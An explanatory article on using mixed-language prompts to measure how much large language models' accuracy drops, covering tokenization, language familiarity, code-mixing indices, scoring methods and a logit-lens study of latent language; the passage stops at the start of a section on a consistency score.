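# Mixed-language prompts as a robustness test for large language models

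## What a mixed-language prompt tests

A large language model is a program that answers or continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. A mixed-language prompt contains text in two or more languages. To test a model's robustness, researchers take questions it can answer in one language, insert words or passages from another, and measure how far its score falls.

Take the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A tester can put it to a model in three ways:

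- all in English: "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?"
- with the title in Korean: "Who wrote 오만과 편견?"
- in English, but after several paragraphs of Korean about something else, say the history of Seoul's street markets.

The right answer is Jane Austen every time. The all-English question is the *clean prompt*. The *drop* is the score on clean prompts minus the score on mixed-language prompts, in points.

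### Matrix and embedded, needed and irrelevant

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, give two versions of the same question: "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", which has the Korean title in an English sentence, and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?", which has the English title in a Korean sentence. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence the *matrix language*, and the language that supplies words or phrases within it the *embedded language*. English is the matrix language of the first question, since the word order, question word and verb are all English. Korean is the matrix language of the second, as shown by the Korean particle 를, which marks the English title as the object of the verb.

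That giveaway is close to the general test described in *Uniform structure* (Myers-Scotton, 2005). In Myers-Scotton's model, only one language, the matrix language, supplies the order of word parts and the markers that tie phrases together, such as subject-verb agreement. Her recordings of Xhosa-English bilinguals in South Africa include the form *ba-treat-w-e*, which is English "treat" with a Xhosa agreement prefix and Xhosa endings, so Xhosa is the matrix language. The embedded language may also contribute a whole phrase with its own grammar, such as "like human beings" at the end of the same sentence. Myers-Scotton limits the model to what she calls classic code-switching (*code-switching* is alternating between languages in a conversation or sentence) and allows that speech in which both languages shape the grammatical frame may be more common. The matrix and embedded labels probably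 fit test sentences, which researchers construct around one language's grammar, better than they fit everything that bilingual people produce.

Neither label is much use for the street-market prompt, where the Korean paragraphs follow Korean grammar, the question follows English grammar, and no sentence mixes the two. The important distinction there is whether the model needs the Korean to answer. A *needed fragment* is inserted text that the model must understand to answer. 오만과 편견 is one, because a model that cannot connect those words with Austen's novel has no basis for an answer. An *irrelevant fragment*, or distractor, is inserted text that the model could ignore and still answer correctly, like the paragraphs about markets.

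The same text can be needed for one question and irrelevant for another. If the question is how old Seoul's markets are, the Korean paragraphs become the most important part of the prompt. The same is true of single words. "Paris is the 수도 of which country?" contains the Korean word for "capital", but a model that knew no Korean could still answer France. A test that swaps every possible noun will therefore include both words the model needs to understand and words it doesn't, and the overall drop in performance averages over the two.

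### Why researchers run the test

Many people already mix languages when they write. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes code-switching as widespread in multilingual communities and increasingly common online, and Park and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which writers use English technical terms in native-language sentences. If mixing languages makes a model perform worse, these users get worse answers than people who write in one language.

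A prompt can also be mixed when the user writes in only one language, because many applications search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt before the model answers. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) surveys methods for finding documents in one language that are relevant to a query in another. When such a system works as intended, the model may receive an English question along with Hindi and Arabic text, only some of which is useful.

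There is also a more theoretical reason to use mixed-language prompts. Translating a title within a question doesn't change which fact is being requested, so it should make little difference to a model that relies on the question's meaning, but it may matter a lot if the model relies on familiar strings of words. Mohamed and colleagues present the test in roughly these terms, as a way to find out whether multilingual fluency reflects understanding or pattern matching.

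Failure on a mixed-language question is not enough to show that a model has merely memorised English phrases. An Austen scholar who reads no Korean would also fail on "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", even though she knows the answer. When a model must understand the foreign fragment to answer, a drop in performance can come from a gap in its vocabulary or from trouble combining two languages that it handles well separately. Park and colleagues' design helps to distinguish these causes because it includes each mixed question wholly in English and wholly in the other language. If a model answers both of those but fails on the mixture, missing vocabulary is a poor explanation. When the fragments are irrelevant, vocabulary is not a problem in the same way, since the model needs none of the foreign words, and the test measures whether it can ignore them.

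### How a model comes to know a language

During training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make that piece slightly more probable. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the typical amount of training text at between 200 billion and 20 trillion pieces. Any connection the model has between 오만과 편견 and Jane Austen comes mostly from the words that appeared around them in this text, so nobody has to give it a Korean dictionary.

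The pieces are *tokens*. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters per token. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also gets its vocabulary from text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with the string "she_shakes_shoes". The procedure starts with the string's sixteen single characters. It merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, s and h, into a new token, "sh". Next it merges the underscore with "sh", and then e with s. After these three merges, the string takes nine tokens.

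When the text is mostly English, the procedure uses most of its merges on English words, and words in other scripts tend to stay split into small pieces. Churchill and Skiena counted tokens for the same sentences in many languages. With the tokenizer of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, Hindi needs 2.56 times as many tokens as English, and Bangla needs 5.85 times as many. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a larger vocabulary, lowers those figures to 1.59 and 1.72. So the same Bangla word in an English sentence may reach one model nearly whole and another in half a dozen pieces. A thousand tokens of Bangla also usually hold less content than a thousand tokens of English, which matters when testers set the length of an inserted passage in tokens.

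Most training text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive holds over 300 billion pages. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Common Crawl acknowledges the imbalance and in December 2024 started the Web Languages Project, which asks speakers of other languages for help. The archive also leaves out pages behind a login, which excludes a lot of social media and, presumably, much casual mixed-language writing.

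The amount of training data also varies widely among languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, lists the contents of FineWeb-2, a filtered web dataset that excludes English. The dataset has 376 million Japanese documents (8.23%) but only 58 million Korean ones (1.27%), although both are the languages of rich, heavily online countries. A *high-resource language* has a lot of digital text available for training, and a *low-resource language* has little.

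### Familiar to which model?

Those two terms describe languages. *Familiarity* is how well a particular model knows a language, and it depends on the model's training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the language shares of several models' training data from the text the models generate without a prompt. The table gives some of these estimates, in per cent, beside the shares in a sample of Common Crawl.

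| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LLM-jp-3 (a Japanese research project) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

Russian is the second most common language on the web, after English, but has a very small share in all of these models. Japanese has a share twenty times as large in LLM-jp-3 as in Llama 3.1. Some developers build much more specialised models. *Bridging Language Gaps* mentions IndicBERT, which covers 12 Indian languages, and AfriBERTa, which covers 11 African languages.

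The shares exaggerate the contrast, because Meta trained Llama 3.1 on far more text overall. Takase and Honda put its Japanese training text at 274 billion tokens, and that of a 13-billion-parameter model in the LLM-jp family at 911 billion, a little over three times as much. The difference still shows in the models' scores on a set of school maths problems. The LLM-jp model scored 66.0% in Japanese and 57.2% in English, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 53.2% in Japanese and 78.8% in English. An English prompt with Japanese inserted is therefore a different test for each model.

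### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers often call their mixed-language prompts adversarial, and they use the word for two quite different procedures.

Some tests insert text that the experimenters expect to disturb the model, using a fixed recipe that doesn't change with the model's responses. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) added set proportions of English, Japanese and Chinese passages to questions. Each passage was about the culture and history of places where people speak that language, and came with an instruction to act accordingly.

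In the other sense, which is the usual one in computer security, a program tries many versions of a prompt, checks the model's answers, and keeps the version that does the most harm. Mohamed and colleagues instead use a fixed recipe, which they illustrate with an English sentence in which the noun "beauty" appears in Arabic, French, German or Chinese. A fixed recipe applies one language to every sentence, whereas a search would try all four on each sentence and report the worst result.

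The two procedures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model answers every clean question correctly, and each of the four translations independently makes it fail on 10% of questions. A fixed recipe then finds a drop of 10 points. A search succeeds whenever at least one translation causes a failure, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, so it finds a drop of about 34 points. The gap would be narrower in practice, because a hard question tends to be hard in every language and so the failures overlap more. But a fixed recipe estimates the typical harm of mixing, while a search estimates something near the worst case, so it makes little sense to rank languages by comparing results from one procedure with results from the other.

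### Three explanations for the drop

A common expectation is that performance drops more when the inserted language is less familiar to the model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, provides some indirect support by reporting that translation quality closely tracks a language's share of web text. The expectation makes sense for fragments the model needs for the task, because it cannot use what it cannot read. The effect of irrelevant fragments is much less obvious. Text in a barely known language might disrupt the model's processing, but it might also be easier to ignore, much as a conversation in an unknown language disturbs a reader on a train less than one she can follow. Anyone who claims that familiarity determines the size of the drop therefore has to specify whether irrelevant text in a less familiar language makes it larger or smaller.

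A rival explanation is that accuracy depends on whether the inserted passage and the question are in the same language. In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, accuracy tended to hold up better when they were. For English questions put to an English-centred model, this explanation and familiarity lead to the same prediction, because English is both the matching language and the most familiar one. If the question is in Japanese, an English passage should do less harm than a Japanese one if familiarity decides, but more harm if matching does. Mohamed and colleagues started from a related hypothesis, that the loss grows with the linguistic distance between the matrix and embedded languages. If so, German words should disrupt an English sentence less than Arabic words do, regardless of the model's training data.

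The remaining explanation is that the drop in performance depends mostly on the task. Translation requires words in a specific language, so nearby foreign text may interfere with the output, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only a letter. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* concludes that tasks which depend on precise linguistic alignment, such as translation, are particularly sensitive. If the task matters most, the same passage should cause a large drop on one task and almost none on another, and a ranking of languages by their effect on translation may not hold for question answering. The explanations are also compatible. Familiarity might determine how the languages rank within a task, while the task determines whether the drop is one point or thirty. Researchers who vary only the inserted language would then find the ranking but miss the effect of the task.

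## How familiarity, mixing and loss are measured

Testing whether familiarity explains the drop requires a measure of familiarity. Studies can't measure it directly, so they estimate it from the language's share of the training data, the number of Wikipedia articles in it, the number of tokens its words take, or the model's score when the whole task is in that language. Text counts are easy to get for thousands of languages. Scores take more work because someone has to translate the test, but they measure the model's own performance.

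### Familiarity from the amount of text

Many developers don't publish the language shares of their training data, so researchers usually substitute a language's share of Common Crawl. *M-GATE* indicates how well this substitute works. Each of 53 models translated a set of English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three judge models rated how much of the original meaning survived. A language's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, correlated at r = 0.86 with the logarithm of its Common Crawl share, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation between languages. The correlation is about as strong within the Indo-European family (0.86) as outside it (0.84), so relatedness to English doesn't account for it.

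The logarithm is important because, on a plot of raw percentages, most of the world's languages would overlap near zero. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in web share adds around 0.12 to the score, whether the increase is from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 0.1% to 1%. German has about 60,000 times the web share of Fijian and scores 0.88, compared with Fijian's 0.29.

Maltese, with 0.003% of Common Crawl, is the most notable exception. It scores around 0.74, while a straight line from Fijian to German would put it at about 0.47. Maltese is an official language of the EU, and *M-GATE* suggests that curated translations and institutional investment make up for the shortage of web pages. That seems plausible, because a model probably learns more about Maltese from a page with an exact English counterpart than from one without. The counts also contain errors, because the program that labels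 web pages by language probably misses some pages in Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha.

A bigger problem is that a language's web share is the same for every model. Among the models in *M-GATE*, which came out between May 2024 and June 2026, average scores on the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The web share of Fijian or Quechua is unlikely to have grown enough in two years to explain the rise.

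Wikipedia counts have the same weakness. In *ChiKhaPo*, Chang and Bafna (2025) used them to measure the resources of a much larger set of languages. Six open-weight models translated single words between English and 2,746 other languages. The study used translation into English to measure comprehension and translation out of English to measure production. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles, with large gains among mid-resource languages and little gain among the highest-resource ones.

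That curve uses the best score among the six models for each language, which hides large differences between them. Aya-101, a model with training in 101 languages, correctly translated 30.8% of Telugu words into English, while Llama 3.1 8B translated 11.4% and Falcon 7B none, so a single article count can't represent all three models. Chang and Bafna also trained decision trees to predict the scores. The average importance was 0.26 for the direction of translation, 0.24 for whether the model officially supports the language, and 0.19 for resource level. These figures varied a lot between tasks, so their order is uncertain, but the predictions depended heavily on features other than resource level.

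Article counts can also badly misrepresent how much people have written. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has around six million articles, more than the German one, because a bot wrote most of them.

The into-English half of *ChiKhaPo* is close to what a mixed-language test should measure, because a model usually has to understand the inserted word, not produce it. Llama 3.1 8B did much better in this direction, averaging 14.0% into English and 3.6% out of it. But single words are a harsh test, and Llama's score on Korean rose from 29.6% to 54.7% when the prompt included a sentence containing the word. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different word lists, but a model may well understand an inserted word in context even if it could not translate that word alone.

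### Familiarity from tokens

The number of tokens a word takes varies between models because their tokenizers differ, but this variation has little to do with what the models know. *M-GATE* measures token cost separately and warns that it does not reflect a model's ability to understand or generate text. Google's tokenizer uses 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, and the same Khmer text can take about six times as many tokens with another provider's tokenizer.

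Token counts are useful for controlling the length of a prompt, but they are a poor guide to whether a model can read it. Chinese, Japanese and Korean use between 2.5 and 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, while European languages close to English use only about 1.1 times as many. Judged by token counts, models would seem to know Japanese far less well than French, though Japanese has a larger share of the web. Part of the gap comes from the writing systems, since a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

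### Familiarity from scores in the language

The most direct way to measure a model's familiarity with the other language is to give it the same questions entirely in that language. If it scores 70% in English and 65% in Korean, it probably reads Korean well enough for this task. The English score is needed for comparison because a model that is bad at chemistry will do badly on chemistry questions in any language.

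The result also depends on the translator. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, tested Llama 2 7B on facts in nine languages. The model received the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "was born in", and scored a point if it gave the right ending a higher probability than any of up to 50 wrong ones. In MLAMA, the dataset they examined, the sentence templates and the names inserted into them were translated separately. This can attach a masculine verb to a woman's name, as with the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The Czech template for capital cities used *kapitál*, which means financial capital.

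Semenov and Sennrich then used Google Translate to translate whole sentences instead. The model's score at naming a country's capital in Czech rose from 52% to 89%. Its overall score rose from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech and from 54.7% to 78.6% in Indonesian. Some of the improvement may come from hints, because Google Translate sometimes added a clarification, such as whether a title belonged to a film. Still, an estimate of the model's familiarity with Indonesian based on the template version would have been far too low.

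Semenov and Sennrich expected fluent wording to help most in languages with little training data, reasoning that a model is more robust to clumsy text in languages it has seen more of. They found no clear trend. Russian, Spanish and Chinese each make up 0.13% of Llama 2's training data, yet fluent wording raised the Russian score by 7.4 points, the Chinese score by 3.9 and the Spanish score not at all. Danish, with 0.02%, gained 7.2 points, while Croatian, with 0.01%, lost 0.3.

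This is compatible with the strong correlation in *M-GATE*, which concerns how well models handle a language when the text has no errors. Familiarity could predict that without predicting how much flawed text lowers performance. However, the evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one model and the training shares span a factor of 13, compared with 60,000 in *M-GATE*. The templates were also worse in some languages than in others. If the Indonesian templates had more mistakes than the Spanish ones, Indonesian would gain more from fluent wording regardless of how familiar the model was with either language. Mixed-language tests have a similar problem, because comparisons between languages are fair only if the prompts contain similar amounts of foreign text.

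### How much mixing is there?

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, describe the amount of mixing with two widely used indices. Let N be the number of words in the text, L the number of words in its most frequent language, and P the number of switch points, meaning places where neighbouring words are in different languages. Then:

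Code-Mixing Index = (N − L + P) / N

Switch-Point Fraction = P / (N − 1)

"Who wrote 오만과 편견?" has four words, two in each language, and one switch point, after "wrote". Its Code-Mixing Index is (4 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The language changes at one of the three boundaries between words, so its Switch-Point Fraction is 1/3, or 0.33. The table adds two prompts based on earlier examples, with the passage about street markets cut to 200 Korean words.

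| Prompt | N | L | P | Code-Mixing Index | Switch-Point Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote 오만과 편견? | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Paris is the 수도 of which country? | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 200 Korean words, then "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" | 205 | 200 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The Paris and Austen questions have the same Switch-Point Fraction, although a model needs the Korean to answer only one of them. The street-market prompt scores near zero on both indices because it is almost entirely Korean and switches language only once. The indices suit sentences with inserted words or phrases, but they are nearly useless for a question that follows a long foreign-language passage, where the length of the passage is a better measure.

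The Code-Mixing Index is 0 for text in one language and can exceed 1. For example, four words that alternate between two languages score (4 − 2 + 3)/4 = 1.25. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the sentence is three-quarters mixed. Neither index depends on which language supplies the grammar.

The index depends on what counts as a word. Winata and colleagues split Korean into morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, and Chinese into single characters. This splits 오만과 편견 into three units (오만 "pride", 과 "and", 편견 "prejudice") and lowers the index for the Austen question from 0.75 to 0.60. The Chinese title, 傲慢与偏见, has no spaces. "Who wrote 傲慢与偏见?" scores 0.67 if the title counts as one word and 0.43 if each of its five characters counts as a word.

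When Winata and colleagues had a language model switch words at random, the average index was 0.78 for Marathi and English but 0.35 for Korean and English. They attribute the low values for East Asian languages to grammar that leaves fewer places for English words. Some of the difference could instead come from how words are counted, because splitting Korean words into more pieces lowers the index of any text that is mostly Korean. These indices are therefore safer for comparing versions of a text in one language pair than for comparing Korean-English text with Marathi-English text.

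### Building the text

The simplest way to make a mixed prompt is dictionary replacement, in which a program looks up a word in a bilingual dictionary and substitutes the translation. The method is appealing because it works for many languages. PanLex, one of the word lists behind *ChiKhaPo*, covers 5,731 language pairs. But the lists that Chang and Bafna combined do not mark which sense of a word each translation belongs to. A program that looks up "capital" for "Paris is the capital of which country?" may well return *kapitál*, which means financial capital, the same mistake as in the Czech templates. The prompt would then test how the model handles a mistranslation as well as mixed languages.

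Word alignment avoids most such mistakes. The tester starts with a full translation of the sentence, and a program called an aligner pairs each word with its counterpart in the translation. Because the counterpart comes from a translation of the same sentence, it usually has the right sense, but it also keeps the ending it needed there. A natural Czech version of the Paris question contains *hlavním městem*, two words in the instrumental case, and pasting them into the English gives "Paris is the hlavním městem of which country?" A Czech speaker would understand this but probably wouldn't write it.

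Mohamed and colleagues tested alignment against rewriting by a language model. For the rewriting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first rewrote the English sentence with gaps where the switches should go, then filled each gap with a suitable word from the translation in a second step. They made 300 samples with each method for each embedded language. GPT-4o compared the two versions without being told which method had produced each, using criteria that included fluency and grammar at the switch points. The rewritten versions did better for every language.

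Using a model to rewrite questions makes the effect of familiarity harder to measure, because that model also knows some languages badly. Winata and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and native speakers rated how well the randomly switched questions kept their meaning. Spanish-English questions averaged 4.96 out of 5, while those mixing English with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, averaged 2.69. A model may therefore do badly on the Toba Batak questions because it doesn't know the language or because the questions no longer make sense. Both problems get worse for languages with fewer resources, so a study that doesn't check its text can find a link between familiarity and the drop in performance that is partly due to bad questions.

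Testers can add grammatical rules to any of these methods. The linguist Shana Poplack's Equivalence Constraint allows a switch only where the two languages' sentence structures are compatible. "The white house" in Spanish is *la casa blanca*, with the adjective after the noun, so "I live in the white casa" breaks the rule. "I live in la casa blanca" is allowed because both languages put a preposition before an article. The other usual source of rules is Myers-Scotton's Matrix Language Frame model, described in the previous section.

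Both Mohamed and colleagues and Winata and colleagues give these rules to a language model as instructions, which is convenient but doesn't guarantee that the model follows them. When they use no grammatical rules, Mohamed and colleagues replace about 20% of the words, chosen at random, while Winata and colleagues cap the share at 50%. A larger drop in one study could therefore simply reflect a larger share of replaced words.

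### Scoring the loss

Studies report the loss either in points or as a relative drop, which is the points lost divided by the clean score. Mohamed and colleagues subtract the clean score from the mixed one, so their losses are negative. The choice between points and relative drop can reverse a ranking of models. In tests by Winata and colleagues, GPT-4.1 fell from 40.10 to 36.83, and OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, fell from 8.60 to 6.59. GPT-4.1 lost more points (3.3 against 2.0), but OLMo had a much larger relative drop (23% against 8%).

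For multiple-choice questions, the score is the percentage answered correctly. When the model writes its own answer, the strictest rule is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. For example, "The novelist Jane Austen" fails if the reference is "Jane Austen". Chang and Bafna considered this unfairly strict for word translation, so they also accepted inflected forms, English synonyms and correct answers with extra text around them. In a hand check of 283 word translations, these looser rules had a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 2.5% each.

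Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "Jane Austen", the answer "The novelist Jane Austen" has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67. Her name in Korean, 제인 오스틴, scores zero against the English reference under both F1 and exact match.

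Winata and colleagues report F1 scores, but these are based on a judge model's grades rather than word overlap. Their clean scores are all exact tenths (8.9, 13.0, 40.1), as they would be if they were simply the percentage of 1,000 questions answered correctly.

Whichever score is used, the tester asks each question twice, once clean and once mixed, so the results are paired. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 clean questions right and 570 of the mixed ones. If the tester treats these as two unrelated samples, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.17). McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting only the questions whose outcome changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

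If 50 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the statistic is 30²/70 = 12.9, which is strong evidence of harm. If 200 changed from right to wrong and 170 from wrong to right, accuracy drops by the same 3 points, but the statistic is 30²/370 = 2.4, which is not strong evidence. In the second case, mixing seems to have changed many answers without making them reliably worse.

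Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. On the grammar questions in *M-GATE*, a model's best and worst scores across three identical runs in the same language differed by a median of 22 percentage points, about twice what sampling noise alone would produce. Those questions were unusually hard, and results on other tests probably vary less. Running the clean prompts twice is still worthwhile, because it shows how many answers change without any foreign text.

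### Harm compared with what?

A drop from the English score may reflect a model's weakness in the other language rather than any harm from mixing itself. Mohamed and colleagues combined three multiple-choice tests of reading, knowledge and inference. Mistral 7B scored 0.57 in English, 0.47 when only the nouns were in Arabic, and 0.35 when everything was in Arabic. A model that handles Arabic badly would produce this pattern even if it had no trouble combining languages, because the mixed prompts contain less Arabic than the all-Arabic ones.

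Qwen 72B, by contrast, scored 0.69 in English, 0.68 in French, and 0.65 in English with French nouns. The mixed score is below both others, and the model does nearly as well in French as in English, so the mixing itself probably caused the drop.

The data from Mohamed and colleagues include 32 such comparisons, covering eight models and four embedded languages. The mixed score is below the English score in all 32, but below both single-language scores in only five. Those five all come from the two largest models, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, with margins of one to three points on scores rounded to the nearest point.

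A score between the two baselines is inconclusive, because the gap between them can mask harm from mixing. Large models score almost as well in French and German as in English, so the gap is narrow and even a small extra loss is visible. For Mistral in Arabic the gap is 22 points, so a large loss could go undetected. The scores therefore don't show that mixing harms only large models.

This second baseline is meant for fragments the model needs to do the task. Irrelevant fragments are better compared with an equal amount of irrelevant English, since otherwise the drop in performance may come from the extra length.

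### Averages and floors

A single figure for the loss across many models depends on how the researcher averages. Winata and colleagues' benchmark, *CodeMixQA*, contains English factual questions rewritten in sixteen mixed-language variants. The table gives each model's score on the original English questions and its average score on the mixed-language versions.

| Model | Clean | Mixed | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
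|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.83 | 3.27 | 8.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.70 | 20.84 | 2.86 | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.30 | 16.48 | 5.82 | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 17.21 | 2.29 | 11.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.00 | 11.38 | 1.62 | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.90 | 8.10 | 0.80 | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 8.60 | 6.59 | 2.01 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.40 | 8.38 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
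| OLMo 3 32B | 7.60 | 7.57 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.40 | 5.16 | 0.24 | 4.4% |

The mean score falls from 16.89 to about 14.6, a relative drop of about 13.5%. Averaging the eleven relative drops in the last column instead gives 11.8%. Winata and colleagues report about 11%, which may be this second figure rounded down.

The two calculations differ because the first gives more weight to models with high clean scores. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models account for nearly half of the points lost, and without them the first calculation gives 9.7%. All of these figures are valid, so a difference of two or three percentage points between studies may come from how the average is calculated or which models are included. The range from 0.2% to 26% is more informative than any average.

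Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 32B have the smallest drops in the table, close to zero, but they also answer only about 8% of the questions correctly in English. This creates a floor effect, because a model with so few correct answers has little to lose, and a few lucky answers on the mixed version can cancel out most of the real losses. A low English score doesn't always hide the drop, since OLMo 3.1 32B starts at 8.6 and loses nearly a quarter of that. But a near-zero drop from such a low score is very weak evidence that a model handles mixed text well.

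In multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A model that falls from 40% to 35% has a relative drop of 12.5%, but it has lost a third of its 15-point lead over guessing. In the fact-completion test by Semenov and Sennrich, which has one right ending among about 51, the floor is around 2%, and Llama 2 scored 2% on the Chinese templates. Clumsy wording could hardly have made that score worse, so the small difference that fluent wording made in Chinese is weak evidence of how well the model handles clumsy Chinese.

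Floor effects can distort the relation between familiarity and the drop. If the models least familiar with a language are also weak in English, their scores can't fall far, and familiarity will seem to matter less than it does. If a researcher uses relative drops to correct for this, a loss of one or two points from a score of 8 becomes a large percentage, and chance differences between weak models start to look like differences in robustness. The simplest fix is to choose questions that the model mostly gets right when the languages aren't mixed.

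## Long passages in another language placed before the question

Instead of replacing words inside a question, researchers can leave the question alone and put a long foreign passage in front of it. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* did this with passages in English, Japanese and Chinese that took up between a fifth and all of the model's input limit. 尾崎, 平岡 and colleagues (2026), in *大規模言語モデルの潜在言語は一貫しているべきか？*, published the same scores again in a Japanese version. (The first author's name is read Ozaki, and the title asks whether a large language model's latent language should be consistent.)

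### The questions and the passages

Geo-culture questions cover facts about countries, such as "What is the capital city of China?", and are written in English, Japanese or Chinese. Translation questions are for single words, such as the Japanese for "flower". They are written in the source language, so a Japanese-to-English question is in Japanese. The team tested translation in both directions between English and Japanese and between English and Chinese. They left out translation between Japanese and Chinese because the two languages share many characters, which makes it hard to tell which language a token belongs to.

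GPT-4o wrote and answered the questions. The team kept only those for which it gave the same answer again and the answer was a single token, which left 2,000 for each setting. Some of the expected answers are still disputable, such as "hamburger" for the national dish of the United States.

Each passage describes the history and culture of the United States, Japan or China and includes an instruction to behave like a person from that country. The English and Japanese passages also include an instruction to think like one, but the Chinese passage, as printed in the appendix, does not. The passages therefore differ in subject and instructions as well as language. A passage about the United States may also contain the answers to some questions about the United States, so it isn't strictly irrelevant. Translating one passage into all three languages would make the test cleaner.

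The passages are much longer than the single sentences that many distractor tests insert, and their lengths differ between models. LLM-jp-3 accepts up to 4,096 tokens, and its passages run from about 845 to about 3,925 tokens. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 accept up to 32,768, and their passages run from about 6,570 to about 32,600. Because the shortest passage for Qwen2.5 is longer than the longest one for LLM-jp-3, it makes little sense to compare how much the two models' performance drops.

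Four worked examples come between the passage and the question. Two are translation requests in Japanese and two are geo-culture questions in English, so the prompt mixes languages even without a passage.

The team reports a score without a passage only for LLM-jp on geo-culture questions. That score is 0.25, compared with 0.24 with the longest passages. The 0.24 matches the model's result for Japanese questions after Japanese passages. Every other setting lacks a score without a passage, so the drop can't be calculated. The results can still show which passage language gives the model its highest score.

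### Three small models

The team chose Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3 to represent models trained mainly on English, Chinese and Japanese. All three are small, with 1 billion, 1.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters.

The labels are only roughly right. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *llm-jp-3-1.8b* model card, LLM-jp's training data had about 1,007 billion tokens of Japanese, 950 billion of English and 0.8 billion of Chinese. This is a more even split between Japanese and English than Takase and Honda inferred from the text LLM-jp generates. They also estimate far more English than Chinese in both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, so English is probably the main language even of the "Chinese" model.

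By these figures, Chinese is the unfamiliar language for LLM-jp, and Japanese is the least familiar of the three for Qwen and Gemma. But all three languages are high-resource, and only the test of LLM-jp comes close to showing what happens when a model barely knows the language of the passage.

### Reading the intermediate layers

The team was mainly interested in the *latent language*, the language whose words are easiest to decode from a model's intermediate layers. They identified it with a method called the *logit lens*.

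A language model processes text in a series of layers. The 1.8-billion-parameter LLM-jp has 24. At each position in the text it keeps a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l and F is that layer's computation. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, W. This produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

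The logit lens applies that last step early:

LogitLens(h(l)) = Wᵀ · LayerNorm(h(l))

LayerNorm is the rescaling, and the result is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. For example, if the question asks for the Japanese for "flower", the lens might decode "flower" at layer 16 and 花 at layer 23. The latent language at layer 16 is then English, although the answer is Japanese. The team used a language-identification program to sort the decoded tokens into English, Japanese and Chinese.

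A seminar talk from the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation (AAMT, 2025) shows why this could matter for questions about culture. The speaker considers a Japanese prompt about the month in which the Japanese school year starts. The right answer is April, but the American answer is September, and the speaker asks whether a model reaches "September" as an intermediate step before the Japanese answer. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that models make key decisions in a representation space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages.

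### The consistency score

To measure how steadily a model keeps to one latent language, the team defined the Latent Language Consistency Score, or LLC Score. It uses only the second half of the layers. The calculation has four steps:

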